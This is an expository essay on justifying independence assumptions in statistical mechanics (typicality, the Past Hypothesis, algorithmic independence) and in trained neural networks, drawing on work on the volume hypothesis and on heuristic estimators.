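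The gas must also keep satisfying the condition, and here the argument faces Loschmidt's reversal objection. Motion preserves volume in the space of microstates, so the microstates that a gas of N molecules can reach by spreading out from the left half fill only 1/2ᴺ of equilibrium. The gas will behave typically from then on, but its past is highly atypical. If we reversed its velocities, it would return to the left half, which almost no other equilibrium microstate would do.

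Whether a state is typical depends on which property we have in mind. An improbable state can still be typical, as Volchan illustrates with 200 coin tosses. Less than one sequence in a trillion has fewer than 50 or more than 150 heads, so we can call the rest typical in their number of heads. But each of those has probability 1/2²⁰⁰, the same as the sequence of 200 heads.

### Choosing a measure

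Whether "most" states behave in some way depends on how we measure sets of states. Goldstein wants a measure that people could have agreed on before they considered the phenomenon to be explained, and that doesn't change as the system evolves. He uses it only to identify negligible sets of exceptions, so the difference between a measure of 1/2 and 3/4 doesn't matter to him.

Werndl (2013), in *Justifying Typicality Measures of Boltzmannian Statistical Mechanics and Dynamical Systems*, asks why the usual measure, volume in the space of positions and momenta, should define what is typical. Pitowsky (2012) argued that it is the natural extension of counting from finite to infinite sets, but Werndl finds his argument unconvincing. Her proposal requires the measure to be invariant, meaning that a set of states keeps its size as the states evolve, and to be suitably related to the probability distributions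 from which the initial state might come.

One of her examples, the logistic map, shows why ordinary volume isn't always suitable. At each step, the map replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). If we spread the starting points evenly, 1 percent of them lie above 0.99. After one step 10 percent do, and in the long run about 6.4 percent do. If we instead distribute the starting points according to the map's invariant measure, about 6.4 percent lie above 0.99 at every step.

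*Reviving Frequentism* (Hubert, 2020) argues that any measure that assigns zero to every set of zero volume would work as well as volume, and that all such measures agree on which behaviour is typical. This agreement is guaranteed only when the exceptions have exactly zero volume. In a gas of N molecules, the states with every molecule in the left half of the container occupy 1/2ᴺ of the volume, which is tiny but not zero. A measure confined to those states meets Hubert's condition and would count them as typical, so we also need a reason to choose a measure that doesn't differ too much from volume.

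Ordinary training does not preserve volume. Gradient descent brings different starting points closer together as it approaches a minimum, so the volume that a set of networks occupies shrinks as they train. However, the distribution from which the programmer drew the starting weights is an obvious candidate for a natural measure on networks.

### Does counting explain anything without the motion?

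Frigg (2009), in *Typicality and the Approach to Equilibrium in Boltzmannian Statistical Mechanics*, objects that counting microstates explains nothing unless we also know how the system moves. If the molecules stood still, or if each one oscillated without affecting the others, the equilibrium region would be just as large, but a gas that started outside it would never reach it. Typical states do not attract atypical ones, as Jos Uffink had also illustrated in 2007. Claiming that most microstates within each macrostate lead to higher entropy does not help either, because whether they do also depends on the motion.

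Goldstein and Nino Zanghì told Frigg that they had meant a different argument, in which the laws of motion are themselves typical of possible laws. Frigg finds this version promising, but his sketch of a proof relies on three unproved conjectures about how chaotic motion explores the space of states. Frigg and Werndl later argued in *Demystifying typicality* (2012) that the motion of a gas is typically epsilon-ergodic. This means that, outside a negligible part of the space of states, the gas eventually spends time in each region in proportion to the region's size. Goldstein is sceptical of such explanations because a gas would need far longer than the age of the universe to visit the whole space.

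Lazarovici and Reichert (2014), in *Typicality, Irreversibility and the Status of Macroscopic Laws*, answer the critics by arguing that typicality is continuous with Boltzmann's H-theorem rather than an alternative to it. Lanford's theorem fits this description well, because it uses the mechanics of collisions to show that nearly all suitable starting states follow the Boltzmann equation for a short time.

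Baldovin and colleagues prove a similar result for the Ehrenfests' simpler model, in which N balls lie in two boxes and a randomly chosen ball changes boxes at every step. When N is large, nearly every run stays close to the average over runs. If 10,000 balls start in the left box, then after 3,466 steps it has on average 5,000 more balls than the right box, with a standard deviation of only about 64. However, this model gets its independence from the fresh random choice at every step, whereas in a gas the independence would have to come from the mechanics.

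Frigg's objection also applies to networks. Even if most networks of some kind had nearly independent neurons, we would still need a reason to think gradient descent finds one of the majority.

### A 1 followed by 360 million zeros

The simplest class to try is all the networks that random initialization could have produced. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated the probability of drawing a trained network, or one that behaves almost identically, from its initialization distribution. For Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights, the estimate was 1 in 10 to the power of 360 million. They compare this to correctly guessing a specific atom in the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row.

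To get this number, Scherlis and Belrose start at the trained weights and move in a random direction until the model's predictions differ from the original ones by a relative entropy of 0.01. They repeat this in many directions and combine the distances into a volume, weighted by the density of the initialization distribution.

The volume is hard to estimate because it grows as distance raised to the power of the number of weights. If the weights can move 1 percent farther in one direction than in another, that direction contributes about 10^134,000 times as much volume. A random sample will probably miss the directions that contribute most, so estimates tend to be too low. Scherlis and Belrose reduce this error by sampling flat directions more often, but they don't know how close their estimate is to the true volume. The threshold of 0.01 affects the estimate less. According to the trend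 they measured, a threshold ten times looser would only reduce the 360 million zeros to about 345 million.

As with the coin sequences, a tiny probability doesn't by itself show that a network is atypical. But a network with random weights cannot predict text, so a trained language model is atypical in the property that makes it useful. Scherlis and Belrose also found that the volume around the model shrank during training, quickly at first and then more gradually. These estimates don't measure whether the correlations between the trained model's neurons are atypical.

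### Networks that fit the data

A better candidate is the class of networks that fit the training data. We can still use the initialization distribution to measure what share of this class has a given property. *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (Chiang et al., 2023) proposed the volume hypothesis, that networks generalize well because good solutions take up more volume than bad ones. Scherlis and Belrose report that Chiang and colleagues tested Guess & Check, a method that draws random weights until a network fits the training data. On very simple tasks, these networks generalized about as well as networks trained by gradient descent.

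The method is infeasible for larger tasks. A random network fits N examples with two possible labels with probability 1/2ᴺ, averaged over all possible labellings. That is about 1 in 1,000 for 10 examples and 1 in 10³⁰ for 100. A random network is more likely to fit a simple labelling, but still too unlikely for the method to work with realistic amounts of data.

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent to train between 10,000 and a million networks per experiment, normally stopping each one as soon as it fitted every training example, and recorded how it labelled a set of test examples. How often training produced a given list of labels correlated well with the list's posterior probability, which is the fraction of random networks fitting the training data that produce the same list.

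But networks that give the same labels can have very different weights. In a ReLU network, we can multiply a neuron's incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10 without changing the output for any input. The resulting weights would be extremely unusual under the initialization distribution. The experiments are evidence that training finds typical functions, but the weights could still be atypical.

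*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) proves that typical networks that fit the training data generalize when a much narrower network could have produced the labels. Arguments of this kind compare two probabilities. The first, p, is the probability that a random network computes the right function. The second is the probability that a network that is wrong on a share ε of inputs fits N random examples, which is (1 − ε)ᴺ, or about e^(−εN). When the second is far below the first, most of the networks that fit must have an error rate below ε. For example, if the right function takes 50 weights of 8 bits each to specify, p is about 2⁻⁴⁰⁰, and 10,000 examples bring the typical error below 3 percent.

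Typical fitting networks can also be much worse than trained ones. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues, 2025) proved this for wide networks that try to recover a matrix from partial information. The Gaussian limit of wide networks explains why. If we multiply two wide random weight matrices, the entries of the product are nearly independent, so knowing some of them hardly helps to predict the others. A typical network that fits the known entries therefore fills in the rest at random, whereas gradient descent can find a simple pattern that connects them. In this example, the independence we would like to assume holds in the typical network but not in the trained one. More depth, by contrast, made the typical fitting networks generalize better.

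### Does training sample fairly?

In its strongest form, the volume hypothesis says that training draws the weights w from the Bayesian posterior, whose density is proportional to

ρ(w) × exp(−L(w)),

where ρ is the density at initialization and L is the loss. Scherlis and Belrose think this is likely false for real networks. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) explains what it would take. The noise in the gradients would have to be equally strong in all directions, stay the same throughout training and have the right overall strength. The posterior would then be invariant under training, as Werndl requires of a typicality measure. Real gradient noise is stronger in directions where the loss curves steeply, and even with ideal noise, training would need an unrealistically long time to reach the posterior.

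Suppose one weight starts as a standard Gaussian, has loss hw²/2, and is trained by gradient descent without noise. After time t its variance is e^(−2ht), whereas the posterior variance is 1/(1 + h). In a steep direction with h = 1, the variance at t = 5 is about 0.00005, compared with 0.5 under the posterior. In a flat direction with h = 0.01, it is 0.90, compared with 0.99. Training therefore leaves far less variance than the posterior in steep directions and hardly changes the variance in flat ones.

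Scherlis and Belrose prefer a weaker version, in which the chance of ending up in a low-loss region is proportional to its volume, however training distributes networks within it. They tested one consequence on an image classifier with 3.4 million weights. They trained one copy normally and "poisoned" another by also training it to do badly on a separate set of images. Both fitted the training data, but the poisoned copy generalized worse and had a smaller volume around it, which agrees with the hypothesis. The result also means that changing the training objective can move a network to an unusual part of the class without making it fit the training data worse.

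### What survives conditioning

Suppose that training did find a typical member of the class that fits the data. We would still need to know whether the parts of such a network are independent. A result from probability theory, the Gibbs conditioning principle, answers this in a simple case. Take n independent parts with density ρ(w), and keep only the outcomes in which some quantity F, averaged over the parts, has an unusual value a. If n is large, any small group of parts is still nearly independent, but each part now has the density

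ρ(w) × exp(λF(w)) / Z,

where λ is the number that makes the average of F equal to a, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

For example, suppose we repeatedly roll 1,000 dice and keep only the rolls that average at least 4.5. The expected average is 3.5, and a roll this high happens about once in 10⁷⁹ attempts. In the rolls we keep, each die shows a six about 35 percent of the time and a one about 5 percent of the time, but knowing one die's value barely helps predict another's. So a collection can be extremely improbable under its original distribution even when its parts are nearly independent. For the same reason, the 360 million zeros are not evidence that the parts of a trained network depend on one another.

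### When fitting data has this form

The work on the volume hypothesis described above does not use this principle, but it applies directly to a network with one hidden layer whose output is the plain average of m neurons, the kind that mean-field theory studies. Fitting an example x with target y requires the average of φ(w·x) over the neurons to equal y, so every training example fixes one such average. If the number of examples N stays the same while the network gets wider, a typical fitting network consists of nearly independent neurons with density

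ρ(w) × exp(λ₁φ(w·x₁) + … + λ_N φ(w·x_N)) / Z.

In the exactly solvable network from the mean-field theory, fitting the data requires the weights to average a. If the weights start as standard Gaussians, conditioning on this average and training by gradient descent both shift their distribution by a and give every pair the same slight negative correlation, so the two produce the same joint distribution. For 256 neurons and a = 1, only about one random network in 10⁵⁷ has an average that high, but the trained network is typical of the random networks that fit the data.

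This agreement depends on the starting weights being Gaussian. Suppose instead that each starting weight is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a = 0.5. In a typical fitting network, 75 percent of the weights are +1 and 25 percent are −1, so their variance is 0.75. Gradient descent adds about 0.5 to every weight, so roughly half end up near 1.5 and half near −0.5, with a variance of 1. The weights are nearly independent in both cases, but the typical distribution gives the wrong variance for the trained network.

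The principle also requires far fewer examples than neurons. Suppose a network's output is a weighted sum of 256 fixed random features, and only the output weights can vary. If these weights start as independent Gaussians, fitting N examples removes N of the 256 directions in which they can vary. The typical size of the correlation between two weights is then about √(N/(255(256 − N))).

| Examples fitted | Typical correlation between two weights |
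|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 |
| 16 | 0.016 |
| 128 | 0.063 |
| 240 | 0.24 |
| 255 | 1 |

Language models usually train on far more tokens than they have weights, so a theorem that assumes few examples doesn't apply to them directly. The table doesn't apply directly either, because they don't fit every token exactly.

Depth causes a different problem, because the output is no longer an average over separate parts. Suppose a network has two layers of m standard Gaussian weights each, and its output is the product of the two layers' average weights. If m is large, nearly all such networks with output 0.25 have both averages close to 0.5 or both close to −0.5. Over this whole class, each weight has variance close to 1.25 and any two have covariance close to 0.25, so their correlation stays near 0.2 as m grows.

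Within each of these two groups, the weights are again nearly independent. We can tell which group a network belongs to by looking at its weights, and also conditioning on the group restores the approximation. For a real deep network, though, nobody knows all the facts to condition on. Even if we did, the principle would establish independence only over random draws of the weights, and neurons with independent weights can still fire together on the same inputs.

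Wu and colleagues similarly suggest extending their estimates to partly trained networks by treating the weights as a structured component, which training has selected to give a low loss, plus a random component. They leave the details to future work. In a gas, the macrostate could count as the structured component, although Wu and colleagues do not make this comparison. We can describe the macrostate using only the density of molecules at each position and velocity, but no one has found a comparably simple description of what training puts into a network.

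## Can a random starting point justify the assumption?

Counting microstates predicts a gas's future well but its past badly. The Ehrenfests' model shows why. It has two boxes of balls, and at each step a randomly chosen ball moves to the other box. Suppose there are 10,000 balls and the left box holds 5,000 more than the right. On average, this difference will fall to 2,500 over the next 3,466 steps. The same calculation works backwards. Among all the moments in an endless run when the difference is 5,000, the average difference 3,466 steps earlier is also 2,500. But if somebody started the run 3,466 steps ago with every ball in the left box, the difference then was 10,000.

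If we reasoned this way about everything around us, we would conclude that entropy was higher yesterday than it is today, and that our memories of yesterday are accidents. Counting microstates at the start of an experiment only moves the problem to an earlier time, because the starting state has a past too. *A Field Guide to Recent Work on the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics* (2008) explains that we can stop this regress by assuming a first moment in time.

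### The Past Hypothesis

The philosopher David Albert made this assumption central to his book *Time and Chance* (2000) and named it the Past Hypothesis, though the idea goes back to Boltzmann. In *The local quantum vacuum as the Past Hypothesis* (2023), David Wallace divides Albert's proposal into two parts. The first is that the universe began in a particular macrostate, which cosmologists will eventually identify and Albert expects to have low entropy. The second is a uniform probability distribution, by volume, over the microstates in that macrostate.

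Nearly all of these microstates should lead to rising entropy, and because nothing came before them, the assumption can't give wrong answers about an earlier time. We learn about later moments by working forward from the beginning, not by counting microstates again. We could not assume a uniform distribution at every moment, because a gas that has spread out can be in only a tiny part of its new macrostate. Goldstein and colleagues therefore conjecture only that, given the Past Hypothesis, an isolated system today has a future, but not a past, that is typical of its macrostate.

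### Low entropy is not independence

In 2006 the philosopher John Earman called the hypothesis a dogma that is "not even false", in a passage that *New Difficulties for the Past Hypothesis* (2020) quotes. He argued that Boltzmann's entropy probably has no clear meaning for the early universe, and that even if it did, a low value would not explain why thermodynamics works so well for ordinary objects.

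Wallace answers the first point by noting that Albert's hypothesis refers to whatever macrostate cosmologists find, and does not require that state's entropy to be well defined. But he sees some circularity in the hypothesis, because physicists choose macrostates that obey simple large-scale laws, which the hypothesis is supposed to justify.

Earman's second point, that low entropy and independence can occur separately, matters more for independence. Lanford's theorem starts from molecules drawn independently from a density f₀. The entropy depends on f₀, whereas independence means that the joint density is the product of the individual densities. A gas at equilibrium has the highest possible entropy, and its molecules can still be independent. If every velocity is reversed in a gas that is still spreading out, its entropy stays the same, below the maximum, but the molecules about to collide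 are correlated.

*Irreversibility and randomness* makes the same distinction, and adds that the assumption of an independent start describes gases in containers that engineers have prepared, not the early universe. It considers this assumption the hardest part of the derivation of Boltzmann's equation to justify. One textbook argues that experimenters usually start from equilibrium, where molecules are independent, but the paper objects that every interesting experiment starts away from equilibrium.

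The paper's own argument uses symmetry. Suppose that swapping any two molecules leaves the probabilities unchanged. By a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, an infinite collection of such molecules is a mixture of cases, and the molecules are independent within each case. For example, tosses of a coin with an unknown bias are independent once we know the bias. If every run must also follow the same large-scale law, the mixture can contain only one case, so the molecules are simply independent. However, this argument assumes the law that independence was supposed to explain, which is close to the circularity Burbury complained about.

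### A start without hidden correlations

Wallace's alternative is to drop the condition on entropy and make an assumption about correlations. Wallace (2021), in *Probability and Irreversibility in Modern Statistical Mechanics*, considers a gas so dilute that correlations among three molecules are negligible. The density f of single molecules then obeys

rate of change of f = free motion + effect of collisions since time 0 + Λ(t)c₂(0).

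Here c₂(0) is the difference between f₂ and f × f at time 0, and Λ(t) maps these initial correlations to their effect at time t. Dropping the last term and using a standard approximation for the second gives the Boltzmann equation. Every earlier step treats both directions of time alike, so the direction of time enters when we drop the last term. The textbook argument is that this term soon dies out, but this argument fails if the initial correlations are arranged in a precise way.

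Wallace explained in a 2014 talk, *The Nature of the Past Hypothesis*, that states with such patterns exist. The only way we know to write one down is to take a simple state, let it evolve and then reverse it. A glass of water is not in such a state because ordinary processes produced it, and they could have produced one only from an equally contrived state. Following this reasoning back in time leads to the condition that the universe began without such delicate correlations.

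Wallace (2011), in *The Logic of the Past Hypothesis*, had already concluded that the condition we need is not about entropy. *Understanding probability and irreversibility in the Mori-Zwanzig projection operator formalism* (2021) describes the condition he proposed, which involves two ways of predicting large-scale behaviour. The first follows the exact motion and discards the fine detail at the end, while the second discards it after every short step. Wallace conjectures that the two agree for every simple starting distribution, meaning roughly one we can describe directly, without referring to how some other distribution evolves.

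Kac's ring illustrates the difference. If it starts all black with randomly placed markers, the two predictions nearly agree for the first ten steps, but they soon disagree if the ring then reverses direction. The all-black state has a short direct description, but to describe the state at the reversal, we have to say how the ring got there.

Wallace doesn't define simplicity precisely, and his conjecture is unproved in general. Theorems by Lanford and by Deng and colleagues support it for a dilute gas, because they start from a simple product of densities. In the discussion after Wallace's talk, Albert agreed that explaining the large-scale laws takes much less than his full hypothesis. He also wanted the low-entropy beginning to account for how we draw conclusions about the past.

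### Why only incoming influences?

Wallace's condition still treats the two ends of time differently. He acknowledges that if the universe has a final state, it will contain the delicate correlations that the initial state lacks. Huw Price, in *Time's Arrow and Archimedes' Point* (1996), objects that people accept this difference too easily. We take it for granted that influences from different places are independent before they meet but not afterwards, and Boltzmann's assumption about collisions is one example.

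*Irreversibility and randomness* quotes a related argument by Bryan Roberts about electromagnetic waves. An oscillating charge sends out waves in all directions. In the reverse process, a ring of charges oscillates in perfect coordination, and its waves converge on the centre. The ordinary process ends with the same coordination, when the surroundings absorb the outgoing waves. If we call only the reverse process an incredible coincidence, we are treating coordination as more likely to come later than earlier, which already assumes a direction of time.

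Weaver answers that causation has a direction, so a collision produces correlations after it and not before. This answer helps only if we accept a direction that the equations of mechanics don't contain. Others deny that the starting state needs an explanation, and Craig Callender defends the Past Hypothesis against Price's criticisms.

### A state prepared without knowledge of the law

Janzing, Chaves and Schölkopf (2015), in *Algorithmic independence of initial condition and dynamical law in thermodynamics*, propose a version of the assumption that applies to a single state and needs no probabilities. They use Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity K(s) of a string of digits s is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The dependence between a state s and a law M is

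I(s : M) = K(s) + K(M) − K(s, M),

the number of bits we save by describing them together instead of separately. Janzing and colleagues postulate that if the state was prepared without any knowledge of the law, this number is zero, apart from a constant that doesn't grow with the length of the descriptions.

A one-to-one law D therefore cannot lower the complexity of the state s it acts on. Anyone who knows D can compute s from D(s), so given D, a description of D(s) is also a description of s. By the postulate, knowing D doesn't shorten the description of s, so K(D(s)) must be at least K(s), again up to a constant.

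For example, suppose 10,000 particles fill a 100-by-100 square in one corner of a grid of a million cells. Giving the size of the square takes about 13 bits, whereas describing a random arrangement of the same particles takes about 81,000. By the theorem, a random arrangement therefore cannot collect in the corner unless somebody chose the arrangement to suit the law.

The theorem is weaker than the second law of thermodynamics, though. If D consists of a simple rule repeated a million times, we can describe the result by giving the initial state, the rule and the number of repetitions, and that number adds only about 20 bits. The particles may have spread over the whole grid by then, so Boltzmann's entropy may have risen enormously while the complexity has barely changed. The postulate also leaves Price's question open, since it applies to the state before the law acts and not to the state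 afterwards.

### The start of training

None of these papers apply their conditions to trained networks, but we can apply them in two ways. The first is to treat the starting weights as the initial state and training as the law.

We know that a programmer set the network's initial state by running a random number generator without consulting the data. We can also train the network again from a different random start and measure how much the result changes. Nobody has comparable knowledge of the early universe, and we cannot rerun it. Price's objection has little force against a trained network, because we know which end of training came first and gradient descent is not reversible.

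Strictly speaking, the starting weights are not random, because a generator can compute millions of them from a 64-bit seed. Their Kolmogorov complexity is therefore at most the length of the seed plus the length of the program. An endless sequence from such a generator would fail the definition of randomness that *Irreversibility and randomness* uses for molecules, but the paper stresses that its definition is stronger than necessary. Wallace's idea of simplicity fits the starting weights better, since they have a short description that doesn't refer to the data.

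Training then makes the weights depend on the data. How much they still depend on the random start varies from problem to problem. If we fit a straight line to many points by least squares, for example, there is normally only one best line, and gradient descent reaches it from every starting point. The random start then has no effect on the final weights, so it cannot justify any assumption about them.

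### The forward pass

The second way is to treat a single run of the network as the process, with the input as the initial state and the weights as the law that turns it into an output. The postulate of Janzing and colleagues applies before training, but training violates its condition by using inputs to choose the weights.

Janzing and colleagues describe a test that shows the effect of such fitting in the simplest case, an increasing function f that maps the numbers from 0 to 1 onto themselves. If the inputs are independent of f, the average of ln f′(x) over them is typically negative. For f(x) = x² and evenly spread inputs, this average is ln 2 − 1, or −0.31. If the inputs instead have density 2x, so that large values are more common, an engineer who wants evenly spread outputs would choose exactly x². Because the function is now fitted to its inputs, the average is positive, at ln 2 −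 1/2, or +0.19.

Least squares shows how large an error the dependence can cause. Let each training example have 50 inputs x, which are independent standard Gaussians, and a target

y = β·x + e,

where β is a fixed list of 50 true weights and e is independent Gaussian noise with variance 1. We choose the weights b that give the lowest squared error on 100 training examples. The error on any example is e − (b − β)·x, so its expected square is

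E[e²] − 2E[e (b − β)·x] + E[((b − β)·x)²].

On the training examples, the first term is 1. The 100 noise values form a vector in 100 dimensions. With 50 weights, least squares matches the part of that vector that lies in a 50-dimensional subspace. That part has half of the vector's squared length on average, so both expectations that involve b are 0.5, and the expected error is 1 − 2 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5.

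On a fresh example, the noise is uncorrelated with b, so the middle term is zero. The input is also independent of b, so the last term equals the expected squared length of b − β. For Gaussian inputs this is 50/(100 − 50 − 1), or about 1.02. The expected error of the same weights is therefore about 2.02.

We can separate the two kinds of dependence by keeping the training inputs and drawing new noise. The table shows the results for different numbers of weights, always with 100 training examples.

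| Weights | Training examples | Same inputs, new noise | Fresh examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 2.02 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 1.90 | 11 |
| 98 | 0.02 | 1.98 | 99 |

With 50 weights, reusing the noise accounts for 1 of the 1.52 difference between 0.5 and 2.02, and reusing the inputs accounts for the other 0.52. If we assumed that the weights were independent of the training data, we would predict an error of 2.02 on the training examples too, four times the true value of 0.5. With one weight, the prediction would be off by about 2 percent.

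The assumption is exactly right for fresh examples, which is why we can measure a network's accuracy on a test set not used in training. It fails if somebody chooses the input after seeing the weights. The difference b − β adds about 1.02 to the expected squared error for a random input, but about 51 for an input of the same typical length that points along b − β.

Neurons that have learned to use the same part of an input can have correlated signals, even when the input is fresh and independent of the weights.

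### What the random start still settles

A random start can still justify some claims about averages over many training runs. In a tanh network, reversing the signs of a hidden neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). If two networks differ only in this way at the start, they will continue to differ only in this way throughout ordinary gradient descent. If both starts are equally likely, a weight leading into one neuron and a weight leading into another in the same layer are exactly uncorrelated over random starts, however long training lasts.

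The two weights may still be dependent, and the result doesn't show how the neurons' activations are correlated over inputs in one trained network. ReLU networks lack this symmetry because negating a ReLU's input doesn't negate its output.

The random start also determines the distribution of any weights that gradient descent never changes. Gradient descent changes a first-layer weight by an amount proportional to the input it multiplies. If a pixel is zero in every training image, the weights that multiply it never change, and they don't affect how the other weights change. After training, they are still random draws, independent of each other, the data and the rest of the network. Weight decay, the common practice of shrinking all weights slightly at every step, makes these weights smaller but keeps them independent.

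Training can also leave whole directions in the space of weights unchanged. Suppose we fit 200 weights to 100 examples by gradient descent. The examples determine 100 directions, and the other 100 keep their starting values. If the starting weights are independent Gaussians with variance 1/200, the unchanged directions add 0.5 on average to the variance, across random starts, of the prediction for a fresh standard Gaussian input. We can calculate this without knowing the targets, but we need the data for the 100 directions that training did reach.

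## Is independence a reasonable default when no correlation is known?

The remaining defence of independence concerns only the person making the estimate, whereas persistence, outside noise, typicality and a random start are claims about the system. Someone who needs E[XY] and has found no relation between X and Y should use E[X]E[Y], and revise the estimate if they find one. Christiano and colleagues call this the presumption of independence and credit a 2012 blog post by the mathematician Terence Tao. They defend the rule by symmetry, since someone who knows nothing about a correlation has no more reason to guess that it is positive than negative.

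### Twin primes

Number theorists have long reasoned this way. A whole number near x is prime with probability about 1/ln x. Twin primes are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, both would hold with probability about 1/(ln x)². Adding up this probability for every x below a billion gives about 2.59 million pairs. The actual number is 3,424,506, which is 32 percent more.

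The difference comes from divisibility. Two unrelated numbers are both odd a quarter of the time, but x and x + 2 are both odd half the time, which doubles the estimate. For any larger prime p, the chance that p divides neither number is 1 − 2/p instead of (1 − 1/p)². This multiplies the estimate by 3/4 for p = 3, by 15/16 for p = 5, by 35/36 for p = 7, and by factors that approach 1 as p grows. The product of all these factors, including the initial 2, is about 1.32. The corrected estimate is 3,425,308, which is off by 0.02 percent.

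The same calculation for x and x + 1 shows how badly the presumption can fail. One of the two numbers is always even, so the factor for p = 2 is zero, and the only pair of primes is 2 and 3. Before noticing this, we would have predicted 2.59 million pairs below a billion and, with probability 1, infinitely many in total. Christiano and colleagues point out that such a probability accounts only for chance, not for the possibility that somebody will find a correlation. The presumption therefore gives us an estimate but no measure of how far to trust it.

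Some correlations are much harder to spot. If cubes and sums of two cubes were independent, the equation a³ + b³ = c³ would have infinitely many solutions in positive whole numbers, about three of them with numbers up to a million, but it has none. The solutions would depend on one another, because any large solution would have to come from a smaller one through an algebraic identity, and there are no small solutions to start from. The presumption of independence was right, however, about a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴. It predicts infinitely many solutions, spread very thinly, whereas Leonhard Euler conjectured in 1769 that there are none. Noam Elkies found a solution in 1988, and the smallest has d = 422,481.

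### Fifteen balls on a table

Christiano and colleagues also apply the presumption to a problem similar to Boltzmann's. Fifteen balls start at random places in the left half of a frictionless pool table, each moving at one metre per second in a random direction. The problem is to estimate how likely it is that most of the balls are in the left half after 20 seconds.

An exact answer requires a joint distribution over 60 numbers, since each of the 15 balls has two position coordinates and two velocity components. If we treat the balls as independent, we need only the distribution of one ball over four numbers. We find the collision rate by multiplying the densities of two balls about to touch, as Boltzmann did for molecules. The probability that a ball is in the left half then approaches 1/2 exponentially and is almost exactly 1/2 after 20 seconds. The calculation takes no longer for 10²⁰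 molecules than for 15 balls.

The calculation leaves out one possibility. If all the balls start out moving almost parallel to the line that divides the table, in separate lanes, they never collide and never leave the left half. The chance that one ball stays in its lane for t seconds is about 1/t, so for 15 balls it is about 1/t¹⁵. This is about 3 in 10²⁰ after 20 seconds, but it shrinks more slowly than an exponential. If the calculated bias towards the left fell by a factor of e every second, the bias from balls staying in their lanes would be larger after about a minute. The calculation leaves this out because it gives each pair of balls a fresh chance to collide at every moment, as if someone redrew the markers on Kac's ring before each step.

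### Rules for an estimator

To make such reasoning precise, Christiano and colleagues define a heuristic estimator. This is a hypothetical program that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess. They want it to have six properties:

- Its estimate of a constant is that constant.
- Its estimate of aX + bY is a times its estimate of X plus b times its estimate of Y.
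- If one of the arguments proves that X is at least zero, its estimate of X is at least zero.
- Irrelevant arguments do not change its estimates.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments does not change its estimates either.
- If no argument connects X and Y, its estimate of XY is the product of its estimates of X and Y.

In 2022 they knew of no estimator with all six. Cumulant propagation, their own best attempt, lacks the third. For example, let X, Y and Z have mean 0 and variance 1, let Cov(X, Y) and Cov(Y, Z) both be 0.9, and suppose nobody has calculated Cov(X, Z). Then

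E[(X − 2Y + Z)²] = 6 − 4(0.9) − 4(0.9) + 2 Cov(X, Z) = −1.2 + 2 Cov(X, Z).

Setting the unknown covariance to zero gives −1.2 for the average of a square, which cannot be negative. So we cannot always set an unknown correlation to zero, because the correlations we do know may rule zero out.

### Maximum entropy

The physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed a more general rule in 1957. Of all the probability distributions that agree with what we know, we should use the one with the highest entropy, because any other would assume information we don't have.

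The presumption of independence is a special case. The entropy of a pair is

H(X, Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − I(X, Y),

where I, the mutual information, is zero if X and Y are independent and positive otherwise. If we know only the separate distributions of X and Y, then H(X) and H(Y) are fixed, and the entropy is highest when X and Y are independent. If we know only the means and covariances, the maximum-entropy distribution is a Gaussian.

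Jaynes's rule also fixes the example. With two of the three covariances known, maximum entropy sets the third to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the average of the square becomes 0.42. X and Z are then independent given Y. This agrees with a second rule of Tao's. When quantities have a known correlation and no sign of any other, the rule treats them as independent given whatever causes that correlation.

But a maximum-entropy distribution does not always exist. Suppose we know that X has mean 0, variance 1 and a fourth cumulant of 100. A Gaussian has the highest entropy for that variance, but its fourth cumulant is zero. We can raise the fourth cumulant to 100 by letting X equal +100 or −100 once in a million times, which adds only 0.01 to the variance and hardly changes the entropy. Making these exceptions rarer and larger brings the entropy still closer to the Gaussian's, so no distribution that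 meets the constraints has the highest entropy. It also makes the average of X⁶ grow without limit. Even when a maximum-entropy distribution exists, Christiano and colleagues often know of no efficient way to calculate with it.

### Neurons or directions?

Both rules require us to choose which quantities to treat as independent, and different choices can give different answers. Suppose two neurons have activations X and Y, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. We could describe the same activations by the rotated quantities U = (X + Y)/√2 and V = (X − Y)/√2. U and V are uncorrelated, and each is zero half the time. If we presume that X and Y are independent, the probability that both activations are +1 is 1/4. This is the same event as U = √2 and V = 0. If we instead presume that U and V are independent, its probability is 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8.

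Neurons and rotated directions can both be independent only if the activations are Gaussian. Maxwell used this fact in 1860, when he derived his velocity distribution by assuming that a molecule's velocity components are independent whichever way we draw the axes. The activations of a ReLU network are not Gaussian, so it matters whether we assume independence between neurons or between rotated directions.

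Christiano and colleagues do not discuss rotated directions, but they describe a case where two independence assumptions disagree even about the sign of the answer. Arrows with weights connect a set of points. The task is to estimate the total weight of all round trips that visit every point once, where the weight of a trip is the product of the weights of its arrows. Take three points:

| From | To A | To B | To C | Average out |
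|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | −1 | – | 3 | 1 |
| C | −1 | 3 | – | 1 |
| Average in | −1 | 2 | 2 | |

There are two round trips, each with weight −3, so the true total is −6. The estimate is 2 × (1 × 1 × 1) = 2 if we treat the arrows leaving the three points as independent choices, and 2 × (−1 × 2 × 2) = −8 if we treat the arrows arriving at the points that way.

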